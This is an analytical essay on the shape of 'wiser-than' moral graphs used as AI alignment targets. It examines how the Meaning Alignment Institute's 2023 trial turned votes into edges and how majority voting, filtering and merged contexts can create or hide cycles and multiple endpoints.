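# Cycles and multiple endpoints in graphs of which values people judge wiser

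## Wiser-than graphs and how to describe their shape

A wiser-than graph is a diagram of values connected by arrows. An arrow from value X to value Y records that people considered the move from X to Y, in some stated situation, a gain in wisdom. The best-known example is the moral graph, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation that works on aligning AI with human values. The institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* set out the idea in August 2023. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) defined it formally and tried it out with 500 Americans.

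The graph is meant to guide the behaviour of language models. Klingefjord and colleagues call it an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. A more familiar target is a constitution, a short list of written principles. In a talk also titled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord complained that a principle of choosing the response that most encourages freedom, equality and brotherhood leaves open what those words mean and when they apply. A model trained on a moral graph would identify the situation it is in and answer according to the wisest value recorded for that situation. The researchers pick that value with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages.

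Klingefjord and colleagues reject both voting on values and averaging them, arguing that people in different circumstances need different values and that people's values improve as they learn. An average would fall in the middle of the range, but the aim is to find the wisest values. The shape of the graph matters because the procedure finds these values by following arrows. This is simple if all the arrows lead to one value. It is much less clear what the procedure should produce if the arrows form a loop or lead to separate values with no arrow between them.

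### Values cards and contexts

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that allows a certain intimacy. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it expresses something the person wants to honour or cherish.

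The researchers describe a value by asking what a person pays attention to when choosing by it. They keep the items that the person regards as part of living well and drop those that only serve some further end. The resulting list, with a title and a one-line summary, is a values card. One everyday word can yield several cards. For "honesty", the researchers show one card about the limits of one's evidence, one about phrasing things so that the listener can respond to what one actually means, and one about whether one's words match an inner sense of truth. Each card is a separate point in the graph, so two people who both say they value honesty may be at different points.

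Every arrow also has a context, a short description of the situation in which the judgment holds, such as "When advising someone in distress". The same two values can therefore have arrows in opposite directions without contradiction, provided the contexts differ. A reader should examine the shape of the graph one context at a time, because pooling several contexts can create loops that no single context contains.

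### What "wiser" means

Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value Y wiser than value X in a context if, once they learn to choose by Y, they no longer need to choose by X in that context. This is typically because Y clarifies what was really important about X, or balances X adequately with other important values. The Meaning Alignment Institute had made the same point more bluntly in 2023, saying that where one consideration is more comprehensive than another, it is enough to consider the first.

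The wiser-than relation is narrower than preference or importance. In the trial, one question concerned a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. Participants agreed that igniting curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and someone who moved from discipline to curiosity would probably say that the move had shown them what they had wanted all along. Participants did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moved between those two would have decided that a different good matters. The researchers call this a shift in focus, and it is not drawn as an arrow. Two wise values that bear on the same problem can therefore have no arrow between them.

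A balancing value joins two chains of improvements that began apart, whereas clarifying a value may only extend a single chain. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later restatement of the approach, gives the example of honesty and tact, which conflict. Respect for the people one is talking to can explain when each should come first. If holders of honesty and holders of tact both judge respect wiser than their own value, respect receives an arrow from each side. Much of the hope that a moral graph will converge rests on people finding enough balancing values. Edelman and colleagues concede that structured models of value of this kind remain mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so there is little evidence yet on how often people find them.

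The definition does not guarantee transitivity, the property that if Y is wiser than X and Z is wiser than Y, then Z is wiser than X. Suppose someone adopts respect as a wiser value than honesty, and people then judge patience wiser than respect because it clarifies what they most wanted from respect in a tense conversation. Patience may lack the concern for truth that respect had kept from honesty. Both steps are gains, but moving directly from honesty to patience need not be. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity and that this needs more research.

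### The sources in Taylor and Chang

The clarifying half of the definition comes from Taylor, who calls such a step an "epistemic gain". *Explanation and Practical Reason*, a working paper of 1989, contains the fullest argument for judging steps in this way. Taylor argues that, contrary to common belief, reason can settle a moral dispute without criteria that both sides accept and that suffice to prove one side right. Deep disputes rarely offer such criteria, but reason can also examine the move from one position to the other. If there is a convincing account of the move from X to Y as an advance in understanding, and no equally plausible account of the move from Y to X, then Y is the better position. Taylor borrows an example from the history of science. Followers of Aristotle could not explain why a cannonball keeps moving after it leaves the cannon. Theories based on inertia explained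 both the motion and why Aristotle's followers had struggled with it, while Aristotle's followers could not give a similar account of the theories based on inertia.

In the form of argument closest to a moral graph, the step from one outlook to the next removes an error. Taylor describes Pete, who screams at his parents and resents his younger siblings because he believes, without ever having put it into words, that the eldest deserves more. Once he sees this belief clearly, he can no longer hold it. He is confident that he has grown because he knows how the change came about, so he doesn't need to measure his old and new outlooks against an outside standard.

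For Taylor, such an argument shows that Y is better than X, and it is addressed to people who hold X. It need not give people who hold a third position any reason to adopt Y. Taylor also doesn't claim that Y is "the ultimate resting point of enquiry", since a later Z may supersede it. The value at the end of a chain in a graph is therefore the best so far along that chain, but people who started elsewhere don't necessarily have a reason to adopt it. Taylor leaves open whether argument can bring very different cultures together, which has to be found out by trying each case. His account rules out arrows in both directions between the same two values in the same context, because the explanation of why moving from X to Y is a gain must not work equally well for moving from Y to X. It doesn't guarantee that there are no loops of three or more values.

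The balancing half comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered* (2004), she asks how anyone can judge one option better overall when it is better in some respects and worse in others. For example, a department might be choosing between two philosophers, the first more original and insightful, the second clearer and more sensitive to history. Chang answers that the judgment relies on a more comprehensive value, here philosophical talent, which has the four qualities as parts and determines how much each counts. This larger value often has no name. She makes the same point in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* about the values that combine a person's moral reasons with their own interests.

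Chang compares values to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which belong where they do because of the picture, but some collections of values have no picture. A person asked to choose the best overall among an efficient corkscrew, a beautiful equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi would not know where to begin, and Chang regards any formula for weighing the three as artificial. She writes that it remains a deep mystery why some values unite and others do not.

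The two philosophers' ideas lead to different expectations about the graph's shape. If every arrow ran from a value to a larger value that contains it, the graph could have no loops, because a whole cannot be part of one of its own parts. It could easily have several endpoints, since some values belong to no common whole. At least one arrow in any loop must therefore record something other than inclusion, perhaps a clarification in Taylor's sense or a mistake. Chang explains how people rank options such as job candidates. Klingefjord and colleagues added the claim that a person who comes to choose by the larger value has become wiser.

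### Paths, cycles and components

A small invented example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Take seven values, A to G, and suppose that in a single context people's judgments produce six arrows, or edges:

A→B, B→C, C→A, D→A, E→A, F→G

A path is a series of edges that one can follow in the direction of the arrows, such as D→A→B. If a path leads from X to Y, Y is reachable from X. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting point, and the example has one, A→B→C→A.

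A strongly connected component is a maximal set of values in which each is reachable from every other. A, B and C form one. D leads to A but is not in this component, because no path leads back to D. A value that is on no cycle forms a component by itself, so the seven values fall into five components: {A,B,C}, {D}, {E}, {F} and {G}.

Shrinking each component to a single point gives the condensed graph. Here it has five points and three arrows, from {D} to {A,B,C}, from {E} to {A,B,C} and from {F} to {G}. A condensed graph never contains a cycle. If several components formed a cycle, every value in them would be reachable from every other, so they would all be one component.

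A terminal component is one that no edge leaves. The example has two, {A,B,C} and {G}, and these are its endpoints. If an edge were added from B to G, the values A, B and C would still form a cycle, but {G} would be the only endpoint because an edge would now leave the cycle. A value with no edges is also a terminal component, even if it has none only because nobody has compared it with anything.

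Every finite graph has at least one terminal component. Start at any point of the condensed graph and keep following arrows. The walk never visits a point twice because there are no cycles, so with finitely many points it must stop, and it can stop only at a point with no arrow leaving it. Since the walk can start anywhere, every value either lies in a terminal component or has a path to one. This is true even if the arrows are drawn at random, so the existence of an endpoint is not evidence that people agree. Readers can learn only from the number of endpoints and their make-up.

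An algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all the components in time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. It follows the edges, numbers the values in the order it reaches them, and records how far back the paths from each one lead. When no path leads from a value back to an earlier one, that value and the still unassigned values reached after it form a component. In the example, a search starting from D passes through A, B and C, finds the edge back to A, and identifies {A,B,C} as a component before {D}. One more pass over the edges shows which components have an edge leaving them.

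### Three shapes

Some graphs have one endpoint consisting of one value. Every other value then has a path to it, so wherever people start, steps that somebody endorsed lead to the same value. This looks like convergence, and the Meaning Alignment Institute offered an argument for treating it that way. If Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty judges Carla's wiser than hers, it may be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, because Alice has already accepted that Betty is wise about the matter. The institute thought this especially fair where the graph has no cycles and so has a clear "wisdom gradient". But endorsing one of Betty's values is a smaller commitment than trusting Betty to judge everyone else's, and Alice might reject Carla's value if she saw it. Pete went through every step of his own change, whereas a path in a pooled graph may join the judgments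 of several people, none of whom would accept the whole path.

Other graphs have one endpoint that is a cycle. Deleting F and G from the example leaves a graph of this kind. All the chains still lead to the same small group of values, but then they circle within it without reaching a final value. This seems to mean that people roughly agree on where wisdom lies but disagree about which value in the group is wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues, however, expect cycles on questions of power that one side must lose, where no balancing value exists, and they say that their process cannot resolve such cases.

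The remaining graphs have several endpoints, each of which may be a single value or a cycle. No path leads from one endpoint to another, although a value lower down may have paths to more than one. This seems to mean that people can refine their values step by step, with somebody judging each step a gain, and still finish in different places. In the full seven-value example, D and E lead into the cycle of A, B and C, while F leads to G. The six edges cover only six of the 21 possible pairs of values, and none of the ten pairs that would link A, B, C, D or E with F or G. Readers cannot tell from the list of edges whether people considered those ten pairs and failed to agree, or were never asked about them.

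## How votes become edges, and what the filters remove

An edge may be missing because people disagreed or because nobody was asked the question, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the graph's makers collected and sorted the votes. Two published accounts cover the 2023 trial, which OpenAI funded and which involved 500 Americans. The Meaning Alignment Institute published its report, *OpenAI x DFT*, in October 2023 (DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the project's name), and Klingefjord and colleagues published a paper in 2024. The two accounts describe the same basic procedure but differ on several details and figures.

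Removing an edge from a graph can never create a cycle or reduce the number of endpoints. No edge leads out of an endpoint, and this remains true after a removal. Any group of values with no edge leading out contains at least one endpoint, so each original endpoint still contains at least one. Adding an edge can create a cycle but can never increase the number of endpoints. A procedure that asks about few pairs or discards many answers therefore tends to produce a graph with few cycles and many endpoints, whatever the participants think.

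### From interview to values card

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and one from a user who wanted to know what weapons the 6 January rioters had used.

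A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. When participants answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a values card, which participants could revise until they were satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

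The interview determines which values can appear in the graph, and it is designed to steer people away from positions on which they would vote against each other. The researchers argue that many conflicts between values are illusory, mainly because what one side calls a value is really a slogan, and sometimes because the two sides have different contexts in mind.

A transcript in the paper shows that a real disagreement can also disappear at this stage. One participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in false religions, and in the end accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition the card does not include. Someone who wants ChatGPT to support believers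 of every faith could hold the same card, and no later vote would reveal their disagreement.

### Merging duplicate cards

People often express the same value in different words, so the researchers kept a pool of standard cards. For each new card, their software searched the pool for cards with a similar meaning, and a language model decided whether any expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same if following either meant paying attention to exactly the same things, and if people who had articulated one would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about. If a participant's card matched, they saw the standard version and said how well it represented them; otherwise, their card joined the pool. When the researchers checked the merged cards with participants afterwards, 95% felt well represented.

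Merging cards can create a cycle. Suppose people judge Y wiser than X, and X′ wiser than Y. If someone later merges X and X′ as the same value, the two edges form a loop between X and Y. The trial largely avoided this because Klingefjord and colleagues collected votes only on the standard cards, so everyone who judged a value read the same text. The risk returns if cards are still being merged while people vote, as the Meaning Alignment Institute had planned in August 2023.

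Merging also affects endpoints. A card that differs slightly but importantly from the standard one never enters the graph, so it cannot become an endpoint. If the software misses a duplicate, one value may appear as two endpoints. The votes then split between two cards, so fewer pairs get enough votes to count.

### Which pairs people judged

A language model first grouped values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another within a group, so participants did not choose which values to compare. If the groups do not overlap, no edge can connect them, and each group must contain at least one endpoint. Several endpoints in such a graph may show only that the model sorted the values into several groups.

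The 85 values in the paper form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 edges can cover at most 2.8% of them. Many of the other pairs are probably not worth asking about, since a value for talking about weapons may have little to do with one for raising children. But a balancing value can come from an unexpected topic, and participants could not link values that the model had not paired.

GPT-4 wrote each story in stages. In the paper's example, a person moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. GPT-4 first named what both values were about, a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then described what the person had learned about the first value, that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone. Finally, it explained how each item on the discipline card had changed. Inspiring examples, for instance, could now come from curious people as well as disciplined ones.

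Each story therefore runs in one direction, and this alone can prevent cycles. Suppose GPT-4 ranked all values on a single scale, perhaps from rigid to nuanced, and proposed only moves up the scale. Participants could accept or reject each move, but no series of upward moves returns to its starting point. As long as a rejected story does not produce an edge in the other direction, the graph would have no cycles even if everyone answered by tossing a coin. GPT-4 was probably not that consistent, and some votes in the trial conflicted. But the more consistent it was, the less we can learn about the participants from the absence of cycles.

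Neither account says whether other participants saw the same pairs with the story reversed. The Meaning Alignment Institute mentions "bidirectional" edges, but these could have come from people who read a single story and thought the person had become less wise. This matters because Taylor's test also requires that there be no equally plausible case for the move back, and people who read only one story cannot compare the two.

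The stories may also persuade participants. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their prompts so that each move would look like a gain in wisdom, because they found that participants could apply the paper's special sense of "wiser" when they had a story in front of them. They compare the stories to deliberation, in which people learn from each other before they vote, and 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. But they list the model's bias as a limitation and say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' own conversations. Until then, some edges may exist because GPT-4's story was persuasive. Such edges make a group of values look more convergent than it is, since each one adds another path to a value judged wiser and may remove an endpoint.

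### Three stories per person

Each participant judged three stories, which the software chose for their closeness to the participant's own card. Five hundred people could therefore give at most 1,500 answers, an average of 21 for each of the 71 pairs in the October report or 15 for each of the 100 edges in the paper. The true averages are lower if some answers went to pairs that never collected enough to be included. Because the software chose stories by closeness, different groups of people judged different parts of the graph, and people whose values lay far from an edge were unlikely to vote on it.

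The accounts differ on which answers participants could give. According to the paper, participants were asked whether the person in the story had become wiser, and could answer yes, no or not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists four answers: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. With only three answers, a "no" could come from someone who disagrees about the direction of the edge or from someone who thinks the two values are unrelated.

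Participants also saw the context in which the judgment was meant to hold. A language model wrote these contexts, including "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make". The second is broad enough to cover both the pregnant girl and the worried parent. If X suits one situation and Y the other, voters who picture different situations will vote differently, and the pair will look contested even though nobody disagrees. Very narrow contexts, however, spread the votes so thinly that fewer pairs reach the minimum and more values have no outgoing edge.

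### The filters

In the paper, an edge requires a majority of participants to agree that one value is wiser than the other. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes stricter rules. It considered a pair only if it had enough votes. It then discarded the edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered, as measured by entropy.

Entropy is low when most people give the same answer and high when the answers spread evenly. If p is the share of people giving a particular answer, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers. With four possible answers it runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 2, when each answer gets a quarter of the votes. Three invented results with 20 votes each show why the institute needed both tests:

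| Increase | Decrease | Unrelated | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.62 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

The pair in the top row has clear support. In the middle row, a majority sees a gain in wisdom and only one person sees a loss, but so many people are unsure or find the values unrelated that the entropy test might reject the edge. The bottom row has the lowest entropy of the three, but nearly a third of voters think the person became less wise, and only the test for a substantial minority would reject that edge.

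Both tests leave some edges out of the graph. If the researchers had drawn a contested pair, X and Y, as two opposite edges, the values would have formed a cycle of two. Without those edges, X and Y have no edge between them, and if neither has another edge leading out, they become two separate endpoints instead of one shared endpoint. The finished graph then looks as if nobody had linked the two values, although people had compared them and disagreed.

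The last filter depends on more than a single pair of values. The Meaning Alignment Institute states that it made no edge "where there would be loops in the graph", so the published graph cannot contain cycles, however people voted.

### Where the two accounts differ

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Four | Three |
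| Size | 71 candidate edges with enough votes | 85 values and 100 edges |
| Conflicts left out | 2 of 71 (2.8%) | About 4% |
| Cycles | No edge that would close a loop | One small cycle, edges ignored |

Both accounts describe a representative sample of 500 Americans, but neither explains why the count grew from 71 candidates to 100 edges. Looser tests for disagreement cannot be the whole explanation, because keeping every candidate would have given the institute only 71 edges. The researchers may also have lowered the minimum number of votes or counted edges differently. In the October report one edge can hold across a set of contexts, while in the paper each edge belongs to a single context, so one old edge could have become several new ones. The paper also does not specify what its 4% is a percentage of.

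The figures for cycles are also hard to compare. The October report omits the number of edges removed by the rule against loops. The paper does not give the number of values in its one small cycle, which could be a contested pair counted as a cycle of two. One rule refuses only the edge that would close a loop, while the other ignores all the loop's edges, so the two can leave different endpoints.

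The written accounts do not give the minimum number of votes, the size of a "substantial minority", the entropy limit or the number of votes behind each edge, so anyone who wants to reproduce the graph will need the project's code and an export of its data. The institute refers readers to both for further detail, and OpenAI (2023) hosts the code in a public repository.

### Why the researchers leave contested edges out

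The Meaning Alignment Institute calls its treatment of disagreement conservative. If people cannot agree which of two values is wiser, the graph should not rank one above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues say they first look for a balancing value, and omit the conflict only if there is none. They call a graph with such gaps pluralistic, because it does not rank the two values and leaves the model some discretion.

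The reasons go back to the design that the Meaning Alignment Institute published in August 2023, before the trial. The institute wanted a process for finding answers that benefit everyone, and it warned against using that process to decide which group should win. If a power struggle showed up as a cycle, the institute proposed to remove the related edges "aggressively" and erase the related votes. The process would then openly fail to settle the dispute and leave it to a method better suited to bargaining. One aim was to keep powerful groups from using the graph against weaker ones, and majorities from using it against minorities.

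This is a reasonable defence of using the graph to guide a model. A model that treats a contested edge as settled could impose one side's view on millions of users, while a gap at least leaves room for judgment. But someone who wants to learn from the graph where people disagree cannot tell the omitted conflicts from pairs that nobody examined. A list of the discarded edges, with their votes, would let that reader tell them apart without changing what the model learns. Erasing the votes, as the August design proposed, would make such a list impossible.

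### How much of the result is a finding

The published graph has no cycles because the researchers removed the edges that would have formed them, so the lack of cycles is not a finding. The counts from before that step are better evidence: one small cycle and two contested pairs out of 71. Both numbers are low, but the procedure had already made conflict unlikely. The interviews had replaced slogans with values that others could relate to, and GPT-4 had picked the pairs and written a favourable story for each.

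The graph also had few places where a cycle could form. Connecting 85 values takes 84 edges, which leaves only 16 of the 100 to close a ring. A ring is a cycle only if all its arrows run the same way round, and a ring of three with randomly drawn arrows is a cycle one time in four. Finding only one small cycle is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if people had compared most of the pairs.

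Klingefjord and colleagues later showed participants their own value beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they instead describe the 89% as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a stronger result, since a person can accept a position as fair without agreeing with it. On either reading, most participants accepted the part of the graph closest to them, but they were not judging the longer chains of edges that lead to its endpoints.

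The votes still show that people who read a case for moving from one value to another seldom objected that the move went the wrong way. That is worth knowing on questions as divisive as abortion, but it doesn't show that the participants agree on which values are wiser. Reversing half the stories would test this directly. The direction of the edges comes from readers' own judgment if they reject the reversed versions, and from GPT-4 if they approve of the move both ways.

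## Why aggregated judgments can form cycles

People who each hold a consistent view can still produce a cycle when a majority decides the direction of each edge. A cycle such as the small one in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial therefore need not mean that anyone was confused.

### Three consistent judges

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in the 1780s while studying elections, and his example also applies to values. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo consider how an AI should advise someone in distress, and judge three values: candour, comfort, and independence (helping people reach their own decisions).

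| Judge | Least wise | Middle | Wisest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | candour | comfort | independence |
| Ben | comfort | independence | candour |
| Cleo | independence | candour | comfort |

Ana and Cleo think comfort is wiser than candour, so the majority view gives an edge from candour to comfort. Ana and Ben think independence is wiser than comfort, which gives an edge from comfort to independence. Ben and Cleo think candour is wiser than independence, which gives an edge from independence back to candour. The three edges form a cycle, although none of the three people's rankings contains one.

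Cycles can form because a different majority supports each edge. A single majority is guaranteed only when people face one question with two possible answers, although Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, notes that people often speak of "the majority" as if it were one identifiable group. With several questions, any two majorities share at least one voter, but there may be no voter who belongs to all of them. Ana, Ben and Cleo each belong to two of the three majorities and lose the remaining vote.

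The votes on a single edge do not show whether it is part of a cycle. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2022) compares Condorcet's case with one in which three voters split two to one over the same pair of options but all rank the third option last. In the second case, it is reasonable to rank the majority's choice first. The votes on that pair are the same in Condorcet's case, but any procedure that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and avoids cycles must leave all three options unranked.

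Values that are left unranked are not necessarily interchangeable. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a definite view of which value is wisest, and whichever value the AI uses, one person considers it the least wise of the three.

### McGarvey's theorem

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that however one draws an arrow between each pair of options, some group of voters with consistent rankings will produce exactly that pattern by majority vote, including any cycles (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*). *What majority decisions are possible with possible abstaining* (2010) notes that the theorem also covers graphs in which some pairs have no arrow.

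The proof uses two judges for each edge. For an edge from X to Y, the first judge ranks Y wisest, X second, and all the other values below them in some order. The second judge puts those other values at the top in the reverse order, followed by Y and then X. Both judges rank Y above X but disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Repeating this for each edge gives every edge a margin of two votes and leaves every pair without an edge tied.

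The trial's graph has 100 edges, so 200 consistent judges could produce any arrangement of arrows on those edges, including one with many cycles. Often far fewer are enough. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that when every pair of options has an arrow, three judges can produce every pattern on up to seven options, and five judges every pattern on up to twelve. For larger such graphs, it cites a 1959 result by Stearns that two more judges than options are always enough.

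McGarvey's theorem is about what is possible, and the 200 judges in the construction would be a strange group, with each edge winning by 101 votes to 99. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the arrows alone about whether the individual judges were consistent, but the sizes of the majorities can be quite informative.

### What a higher threshold rules out

Suppose that the same n judges vote on every pair, that each has a consistent ranking, and that an edge needs the support of at least a share q of them. Take a cycle of k edges. No judge can support all k, because that would mean ranking a value above itself. Each judge therefore withholds support from at least one edge, which makes at least n refusals in total. But each edge can have at most (1 − q)n refusals, so the whole cycle can have at most k(1 − q)n. It follows that k(1 − q)n ≥ n, or

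k ≥ 1/(1 − q)

A cycle must have at least four edges when q = 0.75 and at least ten when q = 0.9. No stronger bound is possible, because when k judges hold rankings that are rotations of one another, as Ana, Ben and Cleo do, all but one of them support each edge of the cycle.

The same count can be used to check an observed cycle. If the same people judged every edge of a k-value cycle, and each person's judgments were consistent, the shares supporting the edges can add up to at most k − 1. Suppose the edges of a three-value cycle have 80%, 75% and 70% support. These shares add up to 2.25, which is above the limit of 2, so either different people judged different edges or some people's judgments were inconsistent.

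Excluding cycles of every length requires a much higher threshold. For a graph of N values, it must be above (N − 1)/N, which Holliday and Kelley consider impractically high for more than a few options. For the trial's 85 values, that is about 98.8%. If every pair of values had an edge, a threshold just above two thirds would be enough. Any cycle of more than three values would then have an edge cutting across it, and that edge would form a shorter cycle whichever way it ran. Repeating this would eventually give a cycle of three, which the threshold rules out. The trial's graph lacks nearly all of these crossing edges, so it could contain a long cycle even with a high threshold.

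Raising the threshold also removes edges that have nothing to do with a cycle. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, cites work by Craig Tovey showing that cycles become scarce under high thresholds because so many pairs are left undecided. Okumura's own example has four options, here called P, Q, R and S and treated as values. P is wiser than Q according to 70% of people, Q is wiser than R according to 66%, and R is wiser than P according to 64%. Each of the three is wiser than S according to 60%. The graph then depends heavily on the threshold:

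| Share an edge must exceed | Edges that remain | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to just under 60% | all six | the cycle of P, Q and R |
| 60% to just under 64% | the three in the cycle | the cycle; S |
| 64% to just under 66% | R→Q, Q→P | P; S |
| 66% to just under 70% | Q→P | P; R; S |
| 70% or more | none | P; Q; R; S |

At 64%, the cycle disappears and P looks like the wisest of its group, although 64% of people think R is wiser than P. S becomes an endpoint, even though a majority thinks each of the other three is wiser. A graph's makers can therefore remove a cycle by setting a stricter rule, without anybody changing their mind.

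### When different people judge different edges

The bound holds only if every judge votes on every edge of the cycle, because a judge who votes on only some of the edges need not reject any of them. Each participant in the trial had three stories, so nobody could have judged every edge of a cycle with more than three edges.

If 60 people are split evenly among the rankings held by Ana, Ben and Cleo, and everyone votes on every pair, each edge of the cycle wins by 40 to 20, and a 75% threshold removes it. But if only people with Cleo's ranking compare candour with comfort, only those with Ana's compare comfort with independence, and only those with Ben's compare independence with candour, each edge wins by 20 to 0. Because every edge is then unanimous, no threshold can remove the cycle, even though all 60 people have consistent rankings.

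Uneven sampling can even create a cycle where a full vote would give a clear order. Suppose 60 people agree with Ana, 20 with Ben and 20 with Cleo. In a full vote, independence beats comfort by 80 to 20 and candour by 60 to 40, so independence is the single endpoint. But if the people who agree with Ana never compare candour with independence, the edge between those two values reverses and creates a cycle.

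Assigning pairs to people at random would largely prevent this, because each share would then estimate the share in the whole group, apart from chance error when votes are few. The trial's software instead chose stories close to the participant's own value. This is sensible if people judge best what they know, but it makes the bound unreliable if people whose own values are close to a pair judge it differently from everyone else.

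"Not sure" answers have a similar effect. If three people are each confident about a different edge of a three-value cycle and unsure about the other two, every edge is unanimous among those with an opinion. Anyone applying the bound should therefore count support as a share of everyone who saw the pair, including those who were unsure or considered the values unrelated.

### Individuals who judge in circles

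So far each judge has been consistent. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that even one careful person can have good reason to judge in a circle, because "better than" is not transitive. Temkin set out their best-known case in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), and Rachels in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998). The case starts with a period of torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse, and a pain slightly milder than that, but much longer, seems worse still. After enough steps, the pain is only a faint discomfort that lasts for an immense time. Yet most people would say the torture is worse than the discomfort, however long the discomfort lasts.

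Temkin explains cycles by arguing that the considerations relevant to a comparison can depend on which two things one is comparing. We compare two similar pains by how long they last, but we compare torture with a faint ache by how intense they are.

Judgments of wisdom may have the same problem, because one value can be wiser than another either by clarifying it or by balancing it with something else. For example, someone might move from honesty to respect, a more balanced value, and then to patience, a clearer form of respect. Later they notice that their patience has let a friend go on believing something false, and conclude that the friend needed honesty all along. Each step looks like a gain when compared only with the previous value, but the third step returns to honesty.

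Defenders of transitivity reply that at least one judgment in such a circle must be wrong. John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that "better than" means "more good than", and that all such comparatives are transitive because of their meaning, just as "taller than" is. Alex Voorhoeve suggests in a 2008 article on the torture case that the mistake might arise because people tend to ignore any respect in which two options are very similar and decide on the others. They ignore the small drop in intensity at each step, but these drops add up to the whole difference between torture and mild discomfort.

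Voorhoeve's explanation is more troubling for a moral graph because participants in the trial mostly compared similar values. If they overlooked a small loss at each step, a chain of edges could end at a value that protects something very different from the first, or even return to the first value. Broome's argument would be decisive if "wiser" had its everyday meaning, but it is harder to apply because Klingefjord and colleagues gave the word their own definition.

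### Whether the definition implies transitivity

On that definition, a person who has learned the wiser value Y no longer needs X. This could mean that Y does everything X did. The relation is then transitive, because if Z does everything Y did, and Y does everything X did, Z does everything X did. The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 wording, that it is enough to consider the wiser value, is close to this reading.

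This reading allows two values to each do everything the other does. A cycle would then mean that all its values are interchangeable, so it would not matter which one a model used. Stories with the move reversed can test this. If the values are interchangeable, people should find that a move in either direction loses nothing, but they should also hesitate to call either move a gain, since swapping a value for its equivalent does not make a person wiser. The trial asked whether the person in the story had become wiser, so firm "yes" votes at every step of a cycle count against interchangeability.

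Another natural reading of the definition requires Y to keep only what was really important about X. Clarifying a value usually involves dropping something that turned out not to matter. But something inessential to respect may be essential to honesty, as in the example of the friend. On this reading, the relation need not be transitive, and a person can go round a cycle without making a mistake at any step.

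Klingefjord and colleagues say that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step in their data, but even a cycle of three values needs two more steps.

If "wiser" means a real improvement and is transitive, one person's correct judgments in one context cannot form a cycle. A cycle must then come from something else, such as a mistake or the pooling of judgments that do not belong together. In a graph built from hundreds of people's votes, pooling is the explanation to check first. A cycle in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that any one person's judgments are intransitive.

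### Merged contexts and duplicate cards

Pooling judgments from different situations can also create a cycle, even when everyone agrees. Suppose everyone thinks comfort is wiser than candour just after a bereavement, independence is wiser than comfort when someone faces a decision, and candour is wiser than independence when someone is in danger and hasn't realised it. If the graph's makers file all three judgments under "when the user is in distress", the judgments form a unanimous cycle. The supermajority bound doesn't apply even if everyone voted on all three pairs, because each person answered about three different situations. Asking the same people again with the narrower contexts would remove the cycle without changing anyone's mind.

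Wrongly merging two cards can create a false cycle, and failing to merge duplicates can hide a real one. If X and X′ express the same value, the chain X→Y→Z→X′ looks like progress from one value to another, but it returns to its starting point.

It may be hard to tell which has happened. Someone who starts with honesty, learns patience and then returns to honesty may now pay attention to different things, such as whether the other person is ready to listen. If so, the later honesty is a refinement of the earlier one, and the chain should stay open. Klingefjord and colleagues' rules allow two cards to be merged only if the people who wrote them would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and would want to correct both cards in the same way. When a cycle depends on a merged card, it is worth asking the people whose cards were merged whether they would.

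### Whether conflicts between groups appear as cycles

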